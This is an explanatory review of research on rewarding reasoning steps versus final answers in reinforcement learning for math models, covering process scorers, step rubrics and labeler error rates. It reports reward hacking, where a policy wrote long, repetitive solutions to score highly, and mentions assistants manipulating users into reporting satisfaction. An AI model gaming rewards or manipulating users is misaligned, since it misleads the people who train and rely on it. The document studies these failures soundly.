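Adding the step scores to the reward backfired because the policy learned to write long, repetitive solutions that scored highly. Filtering solutions by score was safer because the scores affected only which solutions the policy learned from. Even so, filtering wrong answers by score hurt the Llama model's performance, perhaps because the scorer was trained on Qwen's solutions.

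Filtering had only a small effect on soundness. Claude found flawed reasoning in 6% of correct answers after training with filtering and 8% after training without it. One reason to expect a modest effect is that the scorer was only somewhat better than chance at removing flawed answers. Dropping the lower-scoring half of the correct answers removed 66% of the flawed ones, while dropping half at random would have removed 50%. The flawed share of the training examples would fall only from 26% to about 18%.

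Xie and colleagues give separate credit to each step. GPT-5 solves each problem several times and writes a rubric listing what distinguished the correct solutions from the wrong ones. During training, a judge model applies this rubric and links each item to a step. The method compares each step's score with the scores of same-numbered steps in other attempts, and adds the result to the usual advantage for the final answer. This assumes that same-numbered steps are comparable, which isn't always true. One solution's second step may set up an equation while another's solves it.

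An eight-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 72.5% on six math benchmarks, compared with 69.0% when the same kind of rubric gave one score to the whole solution and 67.3% for a strong method that used only answers. The share of solutions stuck in repeated self-correction was 27%, down from 48% with whole-solution rubrics.

The evidence that the steps became sounder is much weaker. On the 2025 AIME problems, 14 of 30 solutions from the model trained with step rubrics had a correct answer and no wrong steps, compared with 10 of 29 from the model trained with whole-solution rubrics. Part of that difference comes from getting more answers right. The second model had 12 correct answers, 2 of them with a wrong step, while the first had no wrong steps in its 14. If two flawed solutions were distributed at random among all 26, both would fall in the second model's group 20% of the time.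 The researchers didn't report this test for a model trained on answers alone, so the results don't show how step rubrics compare with outcome supervision.

Palandye, Glick and Kaul showed in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (July 2026) that rewarding steps can even make the reasoning worse. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on grade-school problems. Their step reward was the share of a solution's steps whose numbers matched those in a reference solution, with a penalty for writing far too many steps. They measured accuracy on 1,319 problems and the quality of the reasoning on 45.

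| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Share of valid chains | Steps matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 33.1 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Final answer only | 53.8 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Steps only | 63.7 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

The model trained only on step rewards had the highest accuracy but the fewest valid chains, and its solutions were further from the correct length than those of the model trained only on answers. The abstract reports that step rewards improved both accuracy and the validity of the steps, but these measurements contradict the second claim.

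The gap in validity, 0.22 against 0.40, amounts to eight chains out of 45 and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is still a useful warning that a step reward that only matches numbers can miss a contradiction between two steps, and that higher accuracy doesn't show that the reasoning has improved. The measure the researchers call "CoT-Pass@1" can't reveal the problem either, because it counts correct answers without requiring a sound chain.

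### From checked answers to human comparisons

None of these training experiments used human comparisons between finished solutions as the reward and then checked the steps. Any conclusion about preference training is therefore an inference, and there are reasons to expect its results to differ.

Uesato and colleagues warn that math is a favorable case for outcome supervision because wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers. In other areas, bad behavior can improve the apparent outcome, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied. The theorem from Wen, Liu and colleagues would apply to comparisons only if sound reasoning made a solution more likely to be preferred.

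Human comparisons may have one advantage over an answer check. If two solutions reach the correct answer, a checker gives them the same reward, but a person can prefer the one without a mistake in its steps. A controlled test by Lightman and colleagues suggests that such judgments can be more useful than answer checks, although the judge in that test was a model trained on 800,000 human labels of individual steps.

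Labelers provide this advantage only if they notice mistakes often enough. Suppose they always reject a flawed solution when they notice the flaw, and otherwise choose it 60% of the time because it reads better. The sound solution then wins most comparisons only if labelers notice more than one flaw in six. If they notice 20% of flaws, it wins 52% of comparisons, so training slightly favors sound reasoning. If they notice only 10%, it wins 46%, and training favors the flawed solution.

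Developers could measure this rate directly using pairs of solutions that reach the same correct answer, where experts have found a mistake in only one. They would count how often ordinary labelers choose the sound solution. The time limit should match the one in real labeling, since a labeler in a hurry may check the answer and skim the steps.
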